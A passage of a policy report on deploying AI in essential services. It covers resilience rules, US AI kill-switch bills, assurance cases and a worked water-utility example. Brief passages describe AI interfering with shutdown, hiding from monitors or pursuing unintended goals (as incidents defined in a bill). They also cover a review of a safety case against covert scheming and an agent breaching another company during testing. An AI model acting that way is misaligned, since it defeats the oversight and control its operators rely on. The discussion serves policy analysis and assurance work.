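The UK's rules require a firm to be able to keep each important service within its impact tolerance during "severe but plausible" disruptions. The firm must test whether it can do this and record the results in a self-assessment that its board approves. A bank could meet part of these requirements by running payments for a day on its old fixed rules, with the AI switched off.

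Both regimes let firms choose most of their own test scenarios. A bank could rehearse the loss of a data centre every year without ever rehearsing what to do when a model responds on time but gives wrong answers. British firms and authorities share a library of scenarios, to which the first AI scenarios were added in 2026. In the AI scenario that the Financial Stability Board describes, a criminal uses AI agents to create false staff accounts and then steals data and money. This is a useful test of security but does not cover failures of the bank's own AI.

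### A nuclear site licence

Of the binding regimes in the table, the British nuclear licence comes closest to requiring all three kinds of proof. Anyone who runs a reactor in Britain needs a licence with 36 standard conditions, and breaking any of them is a criminal offence. The conditions cover any operation that may affect safety, though they don't mention AI.

Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for each such operation, and the safety case must identify the limits that safety depends on. Condition 27 allows the plant to run only if suitable protective devices are connected and working, and condition 28 requires regular tests of those devices. Condition 22 controls modifications, so a new version of a model would need review if it could affect safety. Condition 11 requires the company to rehearse its emergency arrangements.

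A company that wanted AI to adjust a reactor's cooling pumps would have to justify that use at that plant and show that separate devices would protect the reactor if the AI went wrong. However, the plant's licence exists to protect people from radiation, and a reactor that shuts down safely has met that aim even if it leaves a city short of power. Grid rules cover the reliability of the power supply. For example, an American standard requires grid operators to test a backup control centre.

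The water utility couldn't simply copy this regime. Shutting down is the safe choice for a reactor in most emergencies, whereas a water company that shuts down may leave firefighters without water. Nuclear companies also employ many more safety specialists than a small water company can afford.

### Guidance that nobody has to follow

CISA and its partner agencies wrote the most relevant advice for power and water companies. They advise operators to check first whether an established tool would meet the need, because AI adds complexity that someone has to maintain. For operators that do use AI, they recommend the staged tests, limits on AI control and thresholds for returning to a non-AI system described earlier. They also want emergency procedures to include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI.

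The same document ends with a disclaimer that following it is entirely voluntary. It also lists obstacles a regulator would face in making the advice binding. Current international AI standards mostly concern office computing, AI may not meet the safety standards for industrial plants, and auditors may be unable to trace why a system made a decision.

NIST is writing more detailed guidance. Sheh and Stanley's concept note, dated 7 April 2026, says the guidance will address rigorous testing, predictable behaviour, "graceful degradation" (gradual rather than sudden loss of performance) and fail-safe operation. One of the note's examples is an optimisation system that degrades openly in bad conditions while alerting human supervisors. The project's web page, NIST's *Concept Note*, was last updated the same day and has a mailing list and an invitation to contribute, but no draft profile. The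 note gives operators a list of topics but no tests or thresholds.

The Financial Stability Board's consultation opened on 10 June 2026 and closed on 22 July. The board planned to publish a final report later in the year, according to Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI*. Its 12 practices cover all three kinds of proof:

- **Evidence:** firms set performance thresholds, preferably before they see any results, and keep testing with new data.
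- **Limits:** firms list the actions an agent may never take, require two approvals for payments above a set value, and restrict direct access to payment systems.
- **Fallback:** for the riskiest uses of outside AI, firms prepare an exit strategy, which may be another supplier or a manual service.

In one case in the report, a large bank postponed a machine-learning model it had built for its trading business because of local evidence. The bank had expected the model to beat its existing non-AI model, but tests showed that it didn't do so consistently and that its training data didn't represent the data it would receive in use. The bank kept the old model.

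The board also uses "kill switch" more broadly than most people do, to include both a complete shutdown and a gradual transfer from the AI to human operation. Only the gradual transfer gives the service a way to continue.

The Financial Stability Board's practices are a set of options, and the board says it doesn't intend them as an international standard. But the law firm Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* suggests that supervisors may come to use them to judge whether firms meet existing duties on resilience. A bank with no exit strategy for an important model might then find it hard to persuade a supervisor that it complies with DORA. Supervisors in the United States have less to build on. Revised guidance there on how banks manage their models leaves out generative AI and agents, according to Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*,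 submitted to the board.

### US bills on ordered shutdowns

In June 2026, a US government order barring foreign users led Anthropic to suddenly disable two models for everyone. Several bills would give officials explicit power to stop a model, or require companies to be able to stop one.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), now before the U.S. Congress, is the most detailed bill that sets out a shutdown procedure. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It covers AI developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices, and applies to companies that offer such AI to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would require these companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or shut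 the model down.

The department could order any of these actions after a "covered incident". Such incidents include interference with a shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of damage, and concealment from a monitoring system. They also include cases where the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for instance by disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure. An incident at one power company could therefore lead to an order affecting every customer using the same model, although the action must be proportionate.

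When the department writes its rules, the bill requires it to consider a graduated response, which could include moving a dependent operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. The department must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. The clause on emergency orders, however, requires only that the action fit the nature and urgency of the incident, and doesn't separately mention the services that depend on the model.

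After an order, the company would have to notify operators and users "to the extent practicable", with no minimum notice. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to reply, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The bill gives a right of appeal to the company but not to its customers. Companies that defied an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

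Suppose the water utility's dosing AI ran on such a model. If the company took the full 48 hours and the department the full five days, the first review would end after:

2 + 5 = 7 days, or 168 hours

A seven-day wait for a ruling on the appeal is 42 times the utility's 4-hour tolerance. At 80 manual settings a day, its operators would make 560 in that time, and the ruling might go against the company. The utility should therefore plan as if no appeal existed.

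A model that only predicts chlorine doses would cost far less than $100 million to develop, so the bill wouldn't cover it. The bill is more likely to affect the utility's agents, because products that read maintenance reports or plan repairs often rely on the largest language models. The utility would need to know which model each product uses. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione, who runs the security firm Keeper Security, recommends such an inventory and warns that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few models.

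The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a leading developer's model before any harm occurs. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the secretary would have to find in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary finding, so services that depend on the model might get even less warning.

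A third proposal, Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch but let companies decide when to use it. Kennedy tried to speed it through the Senate on 16 September, but fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked the attempt, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

None of the three was law by late November. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in a House committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic*, 2026). Trahan had published a summary of changes to the FRONTIER Act, but no new text. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Its chances may then improve, since Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame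 and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). President Trump could still veto it. In September he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had breached another company, Hugging Face. The bill might not have applied to that breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers companies that offer their models to others, while the breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

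### Should proof be mandatory?

Certavixx Technologies argues that firms should produce an assurance case before they deploy a high-stakes system, and review it whenever the model, its tools or its permissions change. It also wants minimum requirements that every firm must meet, so that good paperwork could not make up for an untested emergency stop. As evidence, it cites earlier systems of regulation in which firms complied on paper while their controls failed in operation, but it gives no figures.

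ITPro reports that 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks said their organisations had no tested way to stop an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks had predicted 60%. The company sells data security products, and the survey wasn't specific to essential services, but it suggests that many organisations won't test whether they can stop an agent unless they are required to.

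The British air traffic failure and Waymo's trouble in the San Francisco blackout are better evidence that untested plans fail, but they don't show whether a legal duty to test would have exposed either weakness in advance. A compulsory test helps only if it resembles the emergency, as the flood at Bellevue Hospital showed.

Opponents' first objection is that a mandate would be too broad. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses drug prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay. Paul's example is a fair criticism of an open-ended law, but it applies less to Lieu's bill, whose cost and revenue thresholds exclude most medical software developers. A hospital could still lose a tool that relied on a covered model.

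Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio told ITPro that a shutdown could disrupt work overnight and cause economic harm if officials triggered it too readily. He also thinks clear rules can encourage adoption, because companies are more willing to invest when they know what regulators expect. His objection is therefore to badly designed shutdowns, though he doesn't estimate their cost.

There is some evidence that fallbacks can cost too much. The independent panel that reviewed the British air traffic failure agreed that spending £10.75 million a year on extra manual staff was not justified. A law that delayed an AI system for two years would also delay its benefits, if they proved real. The Financial Stability Board notes that a firm that doesn't adopt AI may be less able to detect fraud, and in RAND's simulation of a cold week, AI in buildings greatly increased the grid's reserves.

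Small operators have the most practical complaint, because much of the cost of proof is the same for a small service as for a large one. In an example with invented figures, an assurance case costs $400,000, which is $10,000 a site for a utility with 40 sites and $200,000 a site for a company with two. If 20 such companies shared $300,000 of common testing and each spent $100,000 on local tests, each would pay $115,000, or $57,500 a site. Sharing would remove most of the cost, but the small companies would still pay nearly six times as much per site as the larger utility.

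Lawmakers have partly accepted this complaint. The EU's amendments extend simpler paperwork to companies with fewer than 750 staff, subject to financial limits, and Lieu's bill would require the department to consider the burden on small businesses when it decides whom to cover. But simpler paperwork doesn't make a small utility's water safer, so it would be better to excuse a small operator from repeating the supplier's general tests than from testing its own fallback, especially since two sites are much easier to run by hand than 40.

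Much of the disagreement would disappear if the duty depended on an AI system's authority and the consequences of failure. Certavixx gives the example of a single model that could summarise research, recommend loans to a human underwriter or make payments itself. Paul's objection is most persuasive when the model only summarises research, and the case for mandatory proof is strongest when it makes payments. Lieu's bill instead bases its thresholds on computing cost and revenue, so it would cover a very large model that drafts emails but not a small one that sets chlorine doses for a city.

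Neither side has measured how many failures mandatory proof prevents. DORA could supply some evidence, because EU financial firms must already test their plans and report major incidents to their regulators. If firms with more demanding tests recovered faster from the same supplier's outage, supporters would have a much stronger argument for extending the duty to water and power. If they recovered no faster, regulators would have reason to change the tests before imposing them on other sectors.

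## Deciding whether to deploy, and when to decide again

Few regulators set a pass mark for AI in essential services, so the water utility has to judge for itself whether its trials, limits and drills are good enough. An assurance case lays out the evidence for that judgment as an argument, which people who didn't build the system can check before the system goes live.

### Writing the case

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case, an assurance case about safety, in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common layout. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the controller never applies a dose above 3.0". Evidence is a fact that people can trust, such as a test record. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim,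 for example why the results of a bench test in June should apply to a working site in January.

The argument must also address the risks of the specific use. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a plan for a study of AI in emergency care, contrasts this with compliance, where people assume that a product is safe because it meets a technical standard. A dosing controller could meet every electrical standard and still have its dose ceiling set at 30 instead of 3.0.

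The case starts with its top claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, offers a general version, which is that the system will do its job within its defined scope without unacceptable risk. Nobody can test that claim until the scope is specified. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots, recommends naming the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating conditions, the authority, the required performance and the acceptable risk. The utility's top claim might read as follows (the details are invented).

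*In dry weather, version 4.2 of the dosing AI can set the chlorine dose at six named sites, up to 3.0 milligrams per litre, without the residual staying below 0.2 or above 4.0 for more than 4 hours.*

All six sites draw on the same river as the pilot site. Four subclaims support the top claim.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI chooses good doses in dry weather | 2,940 dry-weather doses without a failure at the pilot site, and a month in shadow at the other five | The six sites behave alike | Doses on the same day may succeed or fail together |
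| The limits hold whatever the AI requests | Bench tests of every limit, repeated at one site | The flow meters are accurate | A meter that reads a third too high brings the real dose to 4.0 |
| Staff find out about wrong doses in time | Alarm tests with doses that were deliberately too low | The independent sensors are accurate | Every site has the same make of sensor |
| Staff can take over in time | An announced switch-off of all six sites | Six operators are on shift | Nobody has tried it in a storm |

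The case should be short. Some cases run to hundreds of pages, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) warns that reviewers who have to search for the argument may check mainly the presentation. Ten pages with links to the test records would suit the utility better.

### How a reviewer attacks it

A reviewer should start by assuming that the case is wrong. Engineers call a reason to doubt an argument a "defeater", and *Assurance 2.0* (2020) distinguishes two kinds. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak to support the claim, for example because a claim about storms rests on only five of them. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a logged drop in the residual at one site to 0.1 while the AI was in control.

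Evidence from the wrong conditions is a common weakness. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives the example of concluding that a small drone will receive its signal in the air because it receives it on the ground. Treating 100 trouble-free flights as proof of safety is also a mistake, because a drone with a failure rate of about 3% could produce the same result. The utility's reviewer can look for these mistakes by sorting every result by site, weather and version.

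She should also check whether several pieces of evidence depend on one assumption. Suppose, with invented figures, that the replay, the pilot and the alarm test would each miss a dangerous fault 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, all three would miss it once in 1,000 times. But all three use the same make of chlorine sensor. If one of them misses the fault because the sensor reads too high, the others will miss it too, and the chance that all three miss it rises to nearly one in ten.

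For each limit, the reviewer should ask for a dated test record that names the controller's software version, because a supplier's manual only describes what the designers intended.

A fallback that exists only on paper takes more work to detect. Shelby calls it "fictional" and says firms should treat discovering one as a finding of the highest importance. The reviewer can phone the people on tonight's rota, open the cupboard where the hand-held test kits should be, and ask each operator when they last set a dose.

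Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe a full review of this kind in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Google DeepMind had published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. One step in the argument was that the model would need the stealth of a highly skilled person, because ordinary oversight stops anyone less stealthy. The reviewers found a counter-example in Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million in 2012 when its faulty software sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The software caused this loss without stealth, because it had access to a live system and ordinary controls failed.

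The reviewers also found that the case didn't define "severe harm" or specify whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They then wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the evidence doesn't justify deployment. The utility's reviewer could write a one-page counter-case that begins with a flooded road and two operators off sick.

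### Do assurance cases improve decisions?

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins are proponents of safety cases, but in *Safety Cases* they found very little research on whether the method works. The main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Accounts of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. Most other safety methods have the same gap, so it is no reason to prefer an alternative such as detailed compliance standards.

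The best-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The safety case had taken nearly four years to write and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry's report, quoted in the London Review of Books. It missed the key dangers. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, later described a culture of "paper safety" that produced long, obscure documents with too little input from the people who operated the aircraft.

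Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself encourages such failures. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises two of her criticisms. One is confirmation bias, because people trying to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to ignore the rest. The other is that they often write the case after the design is finished, when changes are expensive. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a case free of confirmation bias.

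Leveson has also written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, a consultant who reviewed her paper, calls this a "bold statement" (*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*). Drilling at sea is dangerous under any rules, so comparing industries can't show that safety cases cause accidents.

Defenders of safety cases have a good answer on timing. Feakins and colleagues say that engineers should begin the case during design and keep it up to date until the system is retired, and Habli and colleagues reject the idea that people only write one at the end. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry. Haddon-Cave's inquiry proposed renaming the documents "risk cases", but the Ministry of Defence refused, according to Feakins and colleagues. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends that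 every case include a negative part, a systematic search for defeaters.

That is a sensible remedy, though an author who believes in the system may not search very hard. The review of DeepMind's case shows that outsiders can find serious gaps, but not that their findings improved a decision. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment. The utility can still justify writing a case, because somebody has to bring the evidence together anyway, but it shouldn't treat the finished case as extra evidence of safety.

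### Who reviews, and who may refuse

Hiring an outside reviewer isn't enough to make a safety case sound. The defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. In November 2025, weeks before the San Francisco blackout, Waymo announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance. The auditors reviewed training and working practices, spent several days on site and confirmed that the company followed industry best practice, Waymo (2025) reports. The announcement mentions no test of a sudden surge in requests like the one that overwhelmed the remote staff that December. Haddon-Cave's list of what went wrong with military safety cases includes "audits of process only".

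A useful reviewer needs the raw records, the right to demand a new test, and enough time. Her pay and promotion shouldn't depend on the launch. Barrett and colleagues also advise reviewers to work out for themselves how the system could cause harm before reading the developer's analysis, so that the analysis doesn't narrow their thinking.

Aviation requires more independent checking where more is at stake. Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, the most critical software has to meet 71 objectives, 33 of them with independence, according to Rushby (2017). Software at the lowest level he lists has to meet 26, 5 of them with independence. The utility could similarly have outsiders check everything that supports automatic dosing, and let its own staff check the AI that drafts the monthly report.

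Time is usually the scarcest of these. The review of DeepMind's case took six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. In England, the law requires every National Health Service (NHS) organisation to assess each digital tool it deploys, in addition to the manufacturer's own assessment. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 83 deployed tools per organisation. The same researchers later found that each organisation had on average about one full-time clinical safety officer to assess them, and that the officers usually had other duties (BMJ Group). If that officer works 220 days a year, each tool gets less than three days a year.

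The English rules divide the work in a way that still suits small operators. The manufacturer writes one case that every customer can reuse, and each customer adds only what is specific to its own site. NHS England is now reviewing both standards.

Somebody must then accept the remaining doubts. Feakins and colleagues call this person the risk owner. British regulators expect the risk owner to reduce a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. For example, if sensors of a different make cost $5,000 each, the utility could remove one of its known doubts at six sites for $30,000. Its risk owner would struggle to call that disproportionate.

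The utility's risk owner should be the head of water operations, who is accountable for the water, rather than the manager of the AI project. Approval should require signatures from the risk owner, the reviewer and an operator who would have to run the fallback. Any one of them should be able to refuse, but whoever does should name the subclaim that failed and the evidence that would change the decision, so that vetoes don't become a habit. The supplier should answer questions but have no vote.

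### What a refusal costs

Supporters of an AI system can fairly object that the existing service never had to pass such a test. Lee and colleagues note that developers often compare AI with people or software that nobody formally certified. In the English data, which cover all kinds of digital tools, 17% of deployments had both required assessments and 70% had neither. A hospital that rejects a new AI because its safety case is weak may therefore keep using an older tool that has none. Researchers could compare tools with and without safety cases to see which cause fewer incidents, but they would have to account for the possibility that better-run hospitals are both more likely to complete safety cases and less likely to have incidents.

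*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that UN and EU rules on automated driving both use human driving as the baseline. *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* (Harvey, 2025) reports that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer suspected serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56 million driverless miles. On those figures, a city that bans the cars accepts more injuries. But in a power outage, driverless cars can all stop and wait for the same few dozen remote assistants, which human drivers don't do. A fair comparison has to cover both average harm and failures that affect many cars at once.

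The utility can make this comparison from its own records. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff breached the chlorine tolerance four times in ten years at the six sites, and that three of those breaches happened during storms. That already exceeds the utility's limit of one breach in ten years across all 40 sites. If the AI prevented every dry-weather breach, refusing it would mean about one more breach a decade, and operators would still spend hours on routine doses.

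Most of the possible benefit is in storms, where the evidence is weakest. Staff breached the tolerance in 1.5% of the roughly 200 storms in those ten years. After five storms without a failure, the upper bound on the AI's failure rate is 45%. To show by counting alone that the AI fails in no more than 1.5% of storms, the utility would need 199 storms without a failure, which would take about ten years. The benefit that could be lost by refusing to deploy the AI is therefore a good reason to collect evidence from storms, but it can't replace that evidence.

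### The possible verdicts

| Verdict | When it fits | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The AI breaches the tolerance in its intended conditions, or nobody can list everything it can do | The supplier corrects the fault and the utility repeats the tests |
| Advice only | The AI does well in shadow, but the limits or the fallback haven't passed their tests | Staff make every decision and the utility records what the AI would have done |
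| Limited authority | The AI, the limits and the fallback have all passed at certain sites and in certain conditions | The AI acts there, and staff act everywhere else |
| Wider authority later | New evidence covers conditions that the first approval left out | Reviewers examine the addition and its effect on the fallback |

If the AI failed in its intended conditions, a divided committee should not compromise by letting it advise operators, because a hurried operator may follow bad advice. Limits on the AI's authority also need to be enforced automatically. If the approval covers only dry weather, the controllers must stop accepting the AI's doses when it rains, even if nobody remembers the condition.

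### What reopens the decision

Leveson writes in a paper published by the MIT Energy Initiative that a large share of major accidents follow a change in a system or in how people operate it. She adds that most companies have procedures for managing change but don't always follow them. The utility should therefore list the changes that suspend its approval and state what restores it.

| Event | What the utility suspends | What restores it |
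|---|---|---|
| A model update | Automatic dosing by the new version | A replay, the known-answer cases and a new run in shadow |
| New equipment | Automatic dosing at that site | Checks of the new part and of every limit that relies on it |
| A change of supplier | All automatic dosing and advice | A new case, which can reuse any tests of the limits and fallback that still apply |
| Wider use | The extension | A local trial and a new staffing calculation for the larger total |
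| Staff cuts | Sites that the remaining operators couldn't reach in time | A drill with the smaller team |
| A failed drill | Enough sites to bring the takeover back within 4 hours | A corrected fault and a passed drill |
| An incident | Automatic dosing wherever the same cause could recur | A known cause, a tested correction and an amended case |

The site controllers can guard against unannounced updates by rejecting any request whose version number isn't on the approved list. A finance manager could also invalidate the case for deployment without changing the AI, by cutting the shift from 6 operators to 4. That would reduce the number of sites that staff can take over in time from 18 to 12, so the manager needs a copy of the list.

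California's rules require a robotaxi company to seek approval again if a change would materially affect its passenger safety plan. Waymo submitted an updated plan in January 2026 for new areas, including San Diego and Sacramento, and for a new vehicle. But it opposed a further requirement for a new 30-day attestation after such changes. Regulators introduced the attestation to make sure that a fleet had road experience before it carried passengers, and Waymo argued that established fleets already have that experience. The argument is reasonable for another district with similar streets, but less convincing when a fleet moves onto a type of road that it has rarely driven.

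Small changes need only the tests they affect. The approval should also expire after a fixed time, since a river can change gradually without any event on the list occurring.

### The utility's verdict

The three signatories agree on limited authority. All the figures are invented.

- The AI gives advice at all 40 sites. Operators choose each setting from the dosing table before they see the advice, and the utility records both.
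- Version 4.2 sets the dose automatically at the six named sites in dry weather, which means less than 5 millimetres of rain in the past 48 hours and less than 4 milligrams of organic carbon per litre in the river.
- Outside those conditions, the controllers reject the AI's doses and staff take over. The AI doses automatically in no storm at any site.
- The approval ends after 12 months, or earlier if an event on the list occurs.

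With 6 operators on shift, each has one site to take over. If the delay is an hour and the work takes 45 minutes, they finish in 1 hour and 45 minutes, well within the 4-hour tolerance.

The signatories will consider automatic dosing in storms once the utility has met two conditions. The first is 29 storms in which the AI's advice would not have failed at any of the six sites, which would put the upper bound on its failure rate at 10%. The five storms from the pilot don't count because they cover only one site. At 20 storms a year, this takes about a year and a half. A single failure would raise the requirement to 46 storms. The supplier must keep version 4.2 available throughout, or the count starts again.

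Staff also have to actually take over the six sites in each storm. If they do so in time in all 29, the upper bound on the fallback's failure rate is also 10%. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, both would happen in at most about 1% of storms, compared with the 1.5% in which staff breach the tolerance now. But one severe storm could cause both the AI and the staff to fail, and taking over when rain is forecast is easier than after an unexpected fault.

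The second condition is therefore an unannounced drill that simulates a bad storm in safe weather. Two of the six operators stay at home, the first dose is delayed by 90 minutes, and road closures lengthen each drive between sites to 30 minutes. Two of the remaining four operators then have two sites each, and should finish in 3 hours and 30 minutes. If they take longer than 4 hours, the AI will continue only to advise during storms. If they finish within 4 hours, automatic dosing during storms will start at only one site, because the 29 storms will have tested only the AI's advice.
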